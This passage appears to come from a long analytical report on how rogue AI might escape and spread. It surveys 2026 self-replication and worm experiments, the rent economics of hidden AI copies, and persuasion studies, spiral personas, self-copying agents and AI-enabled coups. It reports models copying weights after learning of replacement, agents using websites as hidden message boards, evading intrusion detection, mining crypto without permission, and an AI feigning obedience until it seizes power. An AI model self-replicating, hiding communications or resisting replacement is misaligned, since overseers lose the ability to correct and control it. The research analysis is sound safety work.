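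Most of that progress was in installation, not in hacking. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only 8. Opus 4.5 usually transferred them but then failed to get the copy working. Opus 4.6 could do the whole job. Once the target has been hacked, the remaining steps are roughly routine work for a competent system administrator.

However, Claude copied a weaker open model, Qwen3.5-122B, rather than itself. Closed models run on their developers' servers and can't access their own weights, so the researchers left Qwen's files on the first machine for them to copy. The result shows that Claude is good at installing AI systems on machines it has broken into. To spread copies of itself, Claude would also need its own weights, which Anthropic guards.

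The open models did copy themselves, though less reliably. The larger Qwen succeeded in 19% of the runs it didn't refuse, and a newer and much smaller one, Qwen3.6-27B, in 33%. Copies could also make further copies. Starting from one prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, breaking into each in turn. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes. But when the larger Qwen attacked a series of simulated targets, its success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

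In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere describe a worm they built around an open model small enough to run on a single chip. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, but this one examines each new machine and decides how to proceed. Models this small have obvious faults, such as repeating attacks that have already failed and losing track of which machine they are connected to. The researchers compensated with software that stores what the worm's copies discover and shares it among them.

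Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* describes a test network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows workstations and smart devices. The worm exploited nearly three-quarters of the network in a week with no human involvement, according to Goldman's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026). Ordinary worms spread faster, but this one's targets were far more varied than Palisade's.

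In October 2026 Anthropic's researchers asked whether an AI could spread without data-centre chips. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) got an AI model running on 8 of 9 kinds of hardware. They also split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes.

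To test spreading, the researchers simulated a network of eight Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models managed individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the smaller models improved when they could leave notes for later copies. Their success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Zhou and Freeman expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate.

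Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux project, wrote on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still hadn't demonstrated the headline claim. His criticism has merit because, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains, the simulated devices had an open port that required no login, and they were too small to run the model in charge, which ran on a separate server. People can still switch off such a model at its server. Anthropic's researchers concede most of this, calling the result an upper bound and admitting that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

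### Which objections still hold

Critics of these experiments usually object that the files are too big to move unnoticed, that the traffic would reveal the AI, that the test machines had no defences, and that nobody measured whether an AI would try any of this unprompted. The 2026 experiments have weakened some of these objections more than others.

File size is now a weak reason to doubt that open models could spread. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, which can be transferred in 16 minutes at one gigabit per second. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent worked out by itself that the model was publicly available and downloaded a fresh copy instead of sending the file.

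The objection still largely applies to the most capable closed models. Nolan reports that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that is 5,000 gigabytes, which would take about 11 hours to copy over the same connection. The company that holds the file also has good reason to watch for such a transfer.

The objection that its traffic would expose a self-replicating agent is about half as strong as it was. Such an agent leaves signs, such as large transfers, sudden heavy use of chips and network scans. But Air and colleagues point out that large transfers are routine at AI firms, and that their agents varied the method from run to run. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, whereas firms take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. That comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because a model that occupies a company's most expensive chips slows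 down everyone else's work, and staff will complain well before 10 days have passed.

The worry about undefended machines has weakened as far as hacking is concerned, because the Toronto network was more varied and the OpenAI agents of July 2026 broke into a real company. But Palisade's agents never had to find a target, and its researchers think finding one is probably the main bottleneck outside the lab. A suitable server has to be reachable from the internet, be open to attack, and have chips with enough memory. Few servers meet all of these conditions, but more will as models get smaller.

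Whether an AI would try to spread without being told to is the most open question. All of these experimenters told their agents to spread. In Palisade's first test, the larger Qwen refused in 62% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 56%, though rewording the task as a contest or a safety test could get around Qwen's refusals. Air and colleagues also cite one study in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a suitable cluster, and another in which some models tried to copy their weights elsewhere after reading that they were about to be replaced. But AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, although its measure of the ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

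Models sometimes try to replicate when researchers build a situation that invites it, but so far there is little sign that they are inclined to do so otherwise. An AI might still replicate if doing so helped with some other task. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions an agent linked to the Chinese company Alibaba that mined cryptocurrency without permission. A criminal could also tell an open model to spread and then lose control of it.

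Nobody has yet seen an AI carry out the whole process of surviving and spreading outside a laboratory. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, still counts a full escape as hypothetical.

### Paying the rent

An AI could use stolen chips only until their owner noticed, so a patient AI would probably prefer to rent. Suppose that one copy needs a server with eight H100s, a common type of data-centre chip. Air and colleagues put the price of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, or $2.50 to $4 each. At $3 each, the server costs $24 an hour, or $576 a day.

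If the copy earns $700 a day, it has $124 left after paying its $576 rent. A second copy needs a week's rent, $4,032, before it starts to earn, and the first copy takes about 33 days to save that. If every copy did the same and nobody shut any down, one copy would become roughly a thousand within a year. If the copies each earn less than their rent, the population shrinks.

The result depends heavily on the price of a chip:

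| Rent per chip per hour | Cost of one copy per day | Left over from $700 | Days to save a second copy's first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $480 | $220 | 15 |
| $3.00 | $576 | $124 | 33 |
| $3.50 | $672 | $28 | 168 |
| $4.00 | $768 | –$68 | Never |

Depending on where prices fall within the range Palisade found, an AI with a given income can double every few weeks or go broke. A rogue AI would tend to pay the higher prices, since it can't sign a long contract in its own name and may have to pay a middleman.

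A smaller model costs much less to run. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single older chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour, or at most $48 a day. But one big server can hold many conversations at once, so a "copy" on eight chips may be doing the work of dozens of people. The $700 is an assumption, and the real figure could be far higher or close to zero.

The best evidence on whether an AI could earn that much honestly is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients once paid people to do. Evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An AI with no human helpers could hardly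 have supported itself by freelancing in late 2025, but by November 2026 a lack of skill was no longer the obvious obstacle.

The index gives the agent its project, but a rogue AI would have to find a client, win the client's trust and receive the money, perhaps through a bank that requires a passport and a face check. Cryptocurrency avoids some of this, and RepliBench found models good at handling it, but most clients don't pay that way. Fable 5.2 is also a closed model, and an AI that relied on open weights to survive could earn only as much as the open models of the time.

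Competition may be a bigger obstacle than any of this. If Fable 5.2 can do a freelance job, the client can hire Fable 5.2 directly for little more than the cost of the computing. As AI gets better at legitimate work, prices for that work should fall towards this cost, leaving no surplus for an unlicensed copy that pays more for its chips. Reputable companies don't compete in crime, so it is more profitable for a rogue AI, which is probably why METR looked at fraud first. But crime also attracts police attention, which makes hiding harder.

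### When a population takes off

The rent example has a break-even point, and shutdowns add another. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, borrow a model from biology to locate it. A population grows if it adds members faster than it loses them. When each agent works alone:

τ × dN/dt = N × (κq − μ)

Here N is the number of agents, and dN/dt is how fast that number changes. An attempt to add agents takes a time τ and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ new agents on average, and over the same period a fraction μ of the existing agents disappears because they run out of money or someone finds them. The population grows if q is greater than μ ÷ κ and dies out if q is less. The starting number of agents doesn't affect which happens, because doubling N doubles both gains and losses.

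If each agent makes one attempt per round, each success adds one agent, and a tenth of the agents disappear each round, the population grows only if more than 10% of attempts succeed. The larger Qwen's success rate would be high enough at Palisade's first step (19%) but too low at the later steps (9% and 6%). This is only an illustration, because targets on the real internet would be harder and nobody knows the real rate of loss.

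To model agents that work together, Crawley and Tanaka replace q with p(N), the chance that a joint attempt by all N agents succeeds. They assume that p(N) rises with N because a larger group can search through more possibilities, and that one success lets every member add new agents. Under these assumptions, the population tends to grow only if it starts above a threshold. If a lone agent succeeds 5% of the time, every tenfold increase in numbers adds five percentage points, and the break-even rate is still 10%, then the threshold is ten agents. A group of nine will tend to dwindle and a group of eleven will tend to multiply, although the individual agents are identical. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect.

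If this is right, a model could seem safe in a test with a handful of agents but still spread when there are more of them. Crawley and Tanaka therefore propose that developers test gradually larger populations under controlled conditions. The teamwork among OpenAI's agents in July suggests that this possibility is worth taking seriously.

Two of the model's assumptions favour the AI, though. It treats the supply of computers to take over as unlimited, and it holds the rate of loss constant however large the population grows. But an AI would take over the easiest targets first, and a thousand intrusions would attract more investigators than ten. Correcting either assumption could produce an upper limit as well as a lower threshold, so that a population grows rapidly and then levels out. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that their model is a toy and that both quantities could vary with population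 size. Until someone measures them, the model is more useful for identifying what to measure than for predicting a takeover.

### Hidden or powerful

A worm that runs on television boxes would be difficult to get rid of because it would have no central point to switch off. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected boxes to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one infected box would become about a million in two months. But running one very slow instance of the AI takes 15 boxes, so a million boxes could run fewer than 70,000 instances, each taking most of an hour per page of text. They might send spam or guess passwords, but they probably couldn't outwit governments.

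The smallest models are weaker still. Saxton put a model with a billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls his lights and gave it a list of three devices. It followed his rules but reported switching on a garage light that doesn't exist.

At the other extreme, a model with 5 trillion parameters wouldn't fit on the eight-chip server in the budget above. At one byte per parameter, it would need about eight such servers working closely together, costing roughly $4,600 a day. Only a limited number of places rent out equipment like that, and their owners tend to know their large customers. So the AIs that could hide most easily are the least able to take over, and a superintelligence would probably need hardware that is difficult to hide. It would also depend on people to supply electricity and new chips.

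Messages between AI agents can stay hidden too, not only hardware. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that the agents had used at least 12 further websites as message boards. Only their messages had spread, not their weights, and messages take up almost no space.

If small models kept improving, a rogue AI would face less of a conflict between hiding and power, because next year's small model may do what only a large one can do this year. The AI could stay small and cheap to run, wait, and replace its weights with better ones whenever a company published them. It would then face the same difficulty as Sable, since the new model might not share its goals. It could leave the new model instructions, as Anthropic's small models left notes for their successors. If instructions alone were enough to pass on its goals,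 a persona could spread from model to model as text, without copying any weights.

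## Persuasive agents that spread from person to person

A persona stored as text can't run by itself. Someone has to paste it into a chatbot, pay for a server or post it where other people will find it. In this pathway, an AI persuades people to do these things. An AI on an isolated computer has to persuade its keeper, but a spreading persona can fail to persuade nearly everyone who encounters it and still spread, provided that each convert introduces it to enough other people.

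This pathway requires AI that changes minds better than people can, and people who will copy the AI characters that persuade them. To take over, the copies and their followers would also need enough money, votes or official positions to make decisions for everyone else. Researchers have measured persuasion in large experiments, but most of what is known about the copying comes from Reddit threads and online essays. Nobody has seen an AI character's followers gain power over anyone else.

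### Persuasion without a planner

Some versions of the scenario involve a single scheming AI. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes one that combines conversation, social engineering and long-term planning. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) asks whether an AI takeover could happen with no schemer, or, in the words of his subtitle, "without AGI or agency", meaning without any machine that has general human-level intelligence or pursues goals of its own.

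Political movements, companies and religions could all acquire AI tools that work out the most persuasive thing to say. They could use these tools to recruit people and to keep existing members, who would become harder to reach with outside evidence. Eventually a society might be unable to agree on what is going wrong, including with AI, and so be unable to correct it. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes this as a form of selection. Ideologies that urge their believers to spread them already tend to grow, but they lose members and change as people retell them. Highly persuasive AI could remove both limits, and the extreme result would be completely isolated groups or a stable authoritarian state.

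Kokotajlo himself expected something milder. He thought persuasion tools would improve gradually, defences would improve too, and society's collective reasoning would get worse, but not massively.

It is also debatable whether the extreme case would be an AI takeover. If a movement's leaders decide what their AI tools promote, the movement has taken over by using AI. Power would pass to the AI systems only if the leaders too got their beliefs from the tools, or depended on them too much to stop using them.

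### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models. The researchers told the models to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The strongest standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by nearly 12 points. The researchers estimated that an AI with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinion by about 16 points, or 26 to 27 among people who had disagreed at the start.

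Models moved people by 10.6 points when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence, and by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to a person's moral values did worse than those given the plain instruction. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. So there is little support so far for the popular idea that an AI would win people over by finding each person's weak spot.

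The same experiments suggest that a persuasive AI needn't be large. Hackenburg and colleagues had an open model with 8 billion parameters write at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and sent the one that a second model predicted would persuade best. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched an earlier version of GPT-4o. The second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations whose effect on people the researchers had measured. A rogue AI that has to stay small to stay hidden might benefit from this method, but it would have to obtain a similar second model and similar data.

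Elections are a harder test, because most voters already have a firm view of the candidates. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments by David Rand and colleagues before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Smithsonian magazine, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, where Scientific American gives the samples as roughly 1,500 and 2,100 people, the average shift was about ten points. Scientific American quotes Rand as calling the American result "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than that of ordinary campaign advertisements. The participants knew the chatbot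 would try to persuade them.

### AI against paid human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier comparisons of AI and human persuaders and found a negligible average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. The results varied considerably with the model, the subject and the form of the conversation, so AI could still have been clearly more persuasive than humans under some conditions.

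In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI was more persuasive than humans when money was at stake. Their 1,242 participants either took a quiz or tried to talk a quiz taker into a particular answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. When the assigned answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. Claude's influence, unlike the humans', faded as the quiz went on. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people discovering that the AI was unreliable, which suggests that an AI would have trouble deceiving the same person for months.

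*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against much stronger opponents. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional fundraisers who canvass the public, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, and each had about eight hours of paid research time. Prizes were as high as £1,000.

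| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance. The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect in the conversations about opinions, excluding the canvassers' conversations. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average.

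The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants could barely tell which claims were false.

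An AI on the internet would have this advantage whenever it persuades by text, and it could hold thousands of conversations at once. But nothing here suggests that the advantage comes from an irresistible argument or a deep understanding of human psychology. The human persuaders were strangers who had to compose every message on the spot, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. A campaign with prepared answers or a friend the listener already trusts might narrow the gap.

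### Why a few points are not obedience

An effect of 13 points means that someone who rated a policy at 40 out of 100 would typically rate it at about 53 after the conversation, which is a large change for a quarter of an hour. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. But changing a rating requires no sacrifice or commitment.

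Most of the change also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month, so much of the loss probably comes early. A persona that talked with its user every day could keep renewing its influence, but nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

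A takeover would need people to act, and changes in their opinions are a poor guide to whether they will. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The strategies that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue, one of the best ways to change minds, came last of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause.

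The results for donations were similar. In the 2026 comparison with professionals, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. When the same people received another £1 some months later, neither effect was detectable.

Getting a sympathiser to sign a petition or give away 21 pence is real influence, and across millions of people it could decide a close vote. Obedience would mean repeatedly making sacrifices and acting against one's own interests, perhaps in secret. None of these experiments tested that, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve one that did. The evidence shows that today's large average effects consist mostly of small, temporary changes in individuals that ask little of them, but it leaves open how far a much more capable AI could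 push a particular person.

### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Nearly all of these participants had agreed to discuss the subject, but an AI that tries to influence its users without their noticing has to wait for a suitable moment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with the usual features and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

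The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote, those shifts equal about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One reason is that the chatbot had few openings. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never encountered an argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But this can't be the whole explanation, because users whose earlier habits offered more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and their views moved no further. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a proper argument.

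Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were slightly less willing to keep using it. An AI in this position would achieve little by dropping hints, but would give itself away if it argued hard. Velez and colleagues point out that a determined company could do better, since they used a deliberately restrained instruction and no special training. A more capable AI presumably could too.

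The result is strong evidence against a scenario in which a popular chatbot quietly persuades its users of a political position, but much weaker evidence against one in which a persona openly talks about itself. Users come to talk to that persona, so it doesn't need to wait for a subject like economics to come up.

### Characters that users passed on

In 2025, many people posted messages on behalf of an AI character that they believed had "awakened". Adele Lopez looked through hundreds of such accounts, mostly on Reddit, for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). She calls the characters spiral personas because they often used the spiral as a symbol of unity and self-awareness. The personas also persuaded their users to do things that helped more personas appear.

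In the typical case Lopez describes, a heavy ChatGPT user announces in April that the chatbot has woken up. In May the user introduces the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto and gradually stops posting about earlier interests. In June the user and the persona begin a project. It often involves "seeds", short prompts for bringing out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, or "spores", longer files for restoring one particular persona later or on another company's model. By July the AI is writing almost everything the account posts.

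When Lopez tried a few of the seeds on ChatGPT 5, a newer model that these users complained was less responsive, about half her attempts produced a persona of the right sort. Users also moved personas to other companies' models, often at the persona's suggestion. Some manifestos were explicitly meant to get into the training data of future models, which would let the personas spread without further help from users.

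Most of those affected were not psychotic, and Lopez thinks that some cases were harmless or even good for the user. The strongest predictors she found were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. But these are impressions from public posts. She had no comparison group and no count of the people who tried a seed and were unaffected, so we can't tell from her account how often a persona wins someone over.

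It is unclear how much the personas spread from person to person. A sudden rise in cases can come from transmission between users or from a common source. Lopez saw almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, and she mainly suspects an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. GPT-4o was also almost the only model that produced these personas without anyone asking for them. This suggests that one change to one product created thousands of similar personas at about the same time. However, in the few full transcripts she found, the user had often begun with somebody else's seed. The personas probably arose in both ways, in unknown proportions.

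Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user, and stresses that a parasite needn't intend anything. There is also a more ordinary explanation for the users' behaviour, which is that somebody who sincerely believes a chatbot is a conscious being in danger of deletion may copy it out of kindness. The chatbot still gets copied in that case, but the copying depends on a belief that the person could give up.

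### An agent in a few text files

Spiral personas need a person to copy and paste them, but an agent with access to a command line can copy itself. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, discusses agents built with OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work on long tasks. Everything that distinguishes one such agent from another fits into about 50 kilobytes of text files. Anyone can get the software, and the agent thinks using a model that some company already runs.

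In the essay's harmless example, Alice asks her agent to copy itself to a rented server. While she sleeps, it uses her account to create the server, downloads the software, transfers its own text files and starts the copy. Two agents with the same character and aims are now running. The larger Qwen model that replicated in the Palisade experiments takes up 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much as these text files. No one has to steal any weights, and there is no large transfer for a security team to notice.

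The copy still has running costs. Free hosting might be enough at first, and a careless user may have left a credit card where the agent can use it. After that, the agent would need an income and would face the difficulties shown in the earlier budget for a rogue AI, although paying for a model by the word costs far less than renting eight chips around the clock. Human sympathisers could also help. According to the essay, one technology entrepreneur was already trying to build and release self-replicating agents because he thought it would be really cool.

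Copying an agent's files also doesn't guarantee that the copy will have the same character. The same text can produce different behaviour on a different model, and each agent may add to its own files over time. Although the agents are easy to move, they don't reliably preserve any particular goal, which is a disadvantage for an AI with a long-term plan.

In late January 2026 many people thought they were watching such agents form a society on Moltbook, a website presented as a social network for AI agents, most of them running on OpenClaw. The site had lost nearly all its momentum by March. Nobody could easily tell which posts people had faked, which ones agents had written on detailed human instructions, and which were more or less spontaneous. *Personality Self-Replicators* compares this question to whether a chain letter is true, since a message can spread either way. I agree about spreading,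 but the origin of the posts matters a great deal for learning what agents do when left alone. The messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged during the tests of July 2026 are much better evidence that agents can influence one another, because investigators had the transcripts.

Another project of the time, Moltbunker, promised to host agents that no central operator could shut down. According to the essay, it was probably a cryptocurrency scam, but a working version could plausibly appear within a year or so.

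### A reproduction number for personas

Whether a persona spreads or dies out depends on how many new adopters each adopter produces on average. Epidemiologists call the equivalent figure for a disease its reproduction number, R. For a persona that people pass on, a simple version is:

R = people exposed per month × share of them who adopt it × months an adopter stays active

Suppose that each adopter introduces the persona to 20 people a month, 2% of them adopt it, and an adopter stays active for three months. Then R, the average number of people each adopter converts, is 20 × 0.02 × 3 = 1.2. Each generation of adopters is 20% larger than the one before, so ten generations later a generation is about six times as large as the first. If each adopter reaches only 10 people a month, R falls to 0.6 and the persona dies out.

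| Exposures per month | Share who adopt | Months active | R | New adopters in the tenth generation, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 3 | 1.2 | about 6,200 |
| 10 | 2% | 3 | 0.6 | about 6 |
| 20 | 2% | 2 | 0.8 | about 107 |
| 20 | 4% | 3 | 2.4 | about 6.3 million |

These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the example shows how sensitive the outcome is to them. Doubling the adoption rate turns slow growth into very rapid growth, so an AI only somewhat more persuasive than today's could spread much faster. If people stay interested for one month less, the spread ends. A persona also doesn't have to be very persuasive if its followers have a large audience. A post that reaches 2,000 people and converts 0.02% of them wins as many converts, on average, as one that reaches 20 and converts 2%.

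At R = 1.2, growth is slow. If recruits arrive evenly over the three months, a generation takes about six weeks on average, and ten generations take about 15 months. That would give companies time to respond if they were looking for the problem. Growth also leaves fewer susceptible people to recruit. If people adopt the persona only once, R falls to 1 when a sixth of susceptible people have adopted it, and in the standard epidemic model the spread ends after reaching about 31% of them. If susceptible people make up 1% of the population, about one person in 320 would adopt the persona.

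This arithmetic only partly applies to an agent that copies its own files, because it doesn't have to persuade another person for each new copy. It still needs somewhere to run and a way to pay for it, so the number of copies depends on the balance between income and shutdowns, as it does for other rogue AI populations.

### What holds a persona back

A persona competes for attention with everything else people could be reading or doing. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Lopez saw moderators of ordinary Reddit communities remove persona posts fairly quickly. The users then set up their own communities, where they mostly met people who had already adopted a persona, so the number of useful exposures in the formula fell sharply.

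Distrust protects people from persuasive AI less reliably than it seems to. The quiz takers grew more resistant to Claude with experience, but Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. Distrust can also do damage. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, thinks that a world in which AI persuasion skews election results "isn't even close", and worries more about the steady loss of trust in institutions. If people learn to doubt every argument they read, they will be hard to warn as well as hard to manipulate, which would be close to the modest decline in collective reasoning that Kokotajlo expected.

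Companies that run the models have the most direct control. A persona on ChatGPT lasts only as long as OpenAI's model produces it, and if an update started the wave of April 2025, another could presumably reduce it. For agents that copy themselves, the essay lists other places to intervene, including the companies that host the servers and those that handle the payments. An agent could get round some of these measures by switching to another company's model, or to an open one on computers that it or a sympathiser controls. At the time, only the most sophisticated models could keep an agent going for long, but open models have since improved, so this limit is probably becoming less of an obstacle.

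The essay calls these agents "not a likely existential threat" and compares them to computer viruses. In 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to shut down the malicious program Emotet, and within a year it was spreading again. Viruses cost a lot of money and erode trust, but civilisation survives them. The comparison seems fair for agents of 2026. The essay adds that the threat would get more serious as models become more capable, and might eventually merge with the threat of rogue AI in general.

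### Selection without a plan

One could object that spiral personas had no strategy. Some did write manifestos calling for a successor to today's civilisation, with protocols for bringing it about, but Lopez found these attempts very silly and not particularly realistic. A takeover by characters like these is hard to picture.

The usual reply is that selection works without a plan. Personas vary, and the ones that people and agents copy most become common. A version that happens to ask its user for a repost, or to make the user feel needed, will be copied more often than one that doesn't. After enough rounds of copying, the population may look as if someone had designed it to spread. Agents that edit their own files would also solve problems deliberately, so they could adapt faster than a chain letter or an ordinary computer virus.

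The reply is correct, but it explains only why personas might become good at spreading, not why they would be able to govern or want to. Selection may well favour characters that are flattering, mysterious and easy to paste. It could also favour those that collect money and servers, since both make more copies possible, and that is the most plausible link between spreading and power. But there is no obvious reason for it to favour patience, secrecy or a willingness to work with rival personas, all of which a takeover would probably require.

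Selection may also limit the harm. *Persona Parasitology* works out what Lopez's comparison would predict. A parasite that spreads by contact does badly if it makes its host too sick to go out too soon. Similarly, a user who loses their job and every friend because of a persona loses most of the people they might have told about it. On this reasoning, the most successful personas would be fairly pleasant to live with, making them less alarming individually but harder to get rid of.

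A more capable AI wouldn't have to rely on selection, since it could design a persona for a purpose and choose whom to approach. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that it could skip the public and begin with the heads of AI companies, who tend to expect AI to turn out well and are fond of what they have built. We can infer very little from an average effect on thousands of paid volunteers about whether months of daily contact would persuade one particular executive. But even an executive who trusted an AI completely would have to deal with a board, staff and competitors. To gain control, the AI would need many people to act together, and it would be easier to find them in an existing group than to convert them one at a time.

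## Alliances with human factions

An AI that is too weak to defeat humanity might still be able to help one group of humans defeat another. Governments, armies, companies and rebel movements already have money, weapons and people who follow orders, and many of them fear a human rival more than they fear any AI. An AI could help such a faction by stealing an enemy's secrets or designing weapons, for example. In return, a friendly government can supply the chips and electricity that a rogue AI on the open internet has to rent or steal. It can also post guards around the data centre and make it a crime to interfere.

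The idea dates back to at least 2016, when Lukas Gloor suggested that a superintelligence could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). It would prefer governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain" and promise to help them dominate the world. A present-day model would also have to send its weights.

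The hard part for the AI is taking power at the end from allies who have just won and still hold the weapons. It has to be weak enough to need these allies, as in Bales's Goldilocks zone, but strong enough to take power from them.

### Who is using whom

Some people might side with an AI knowing that it has its own aims, because they expect it to govern better than their politicians or hate their enemies enough not to care what those aims are. A larger number might help an AI while believing that they are using it. For example, a general whose staff relies on an AI for planning wouldn't regard himself as its ally, but if the AI is misaligned, its influence still grows when he follows its advice.

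A leader could also seize power with an AI that really does obey. The AI might do nearly all the work, but a human would decide what happened afterwards, so this would be a human takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that such a takeover requires a fairly well-aligned AI, because nobody can set up a dictatorship with systems that don't reliably do what they are told. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment doesn't have to do so in principle.

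The leader of a coup that relies on AI may not know whether it is a human takeover or one stage of an AI takeover, because an AI that only pretends to obey behaves just like an obedient one until it no longer needs the leader. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a coup with such an AI might succeed for a while, until the AI seized power from the people who had staged it.

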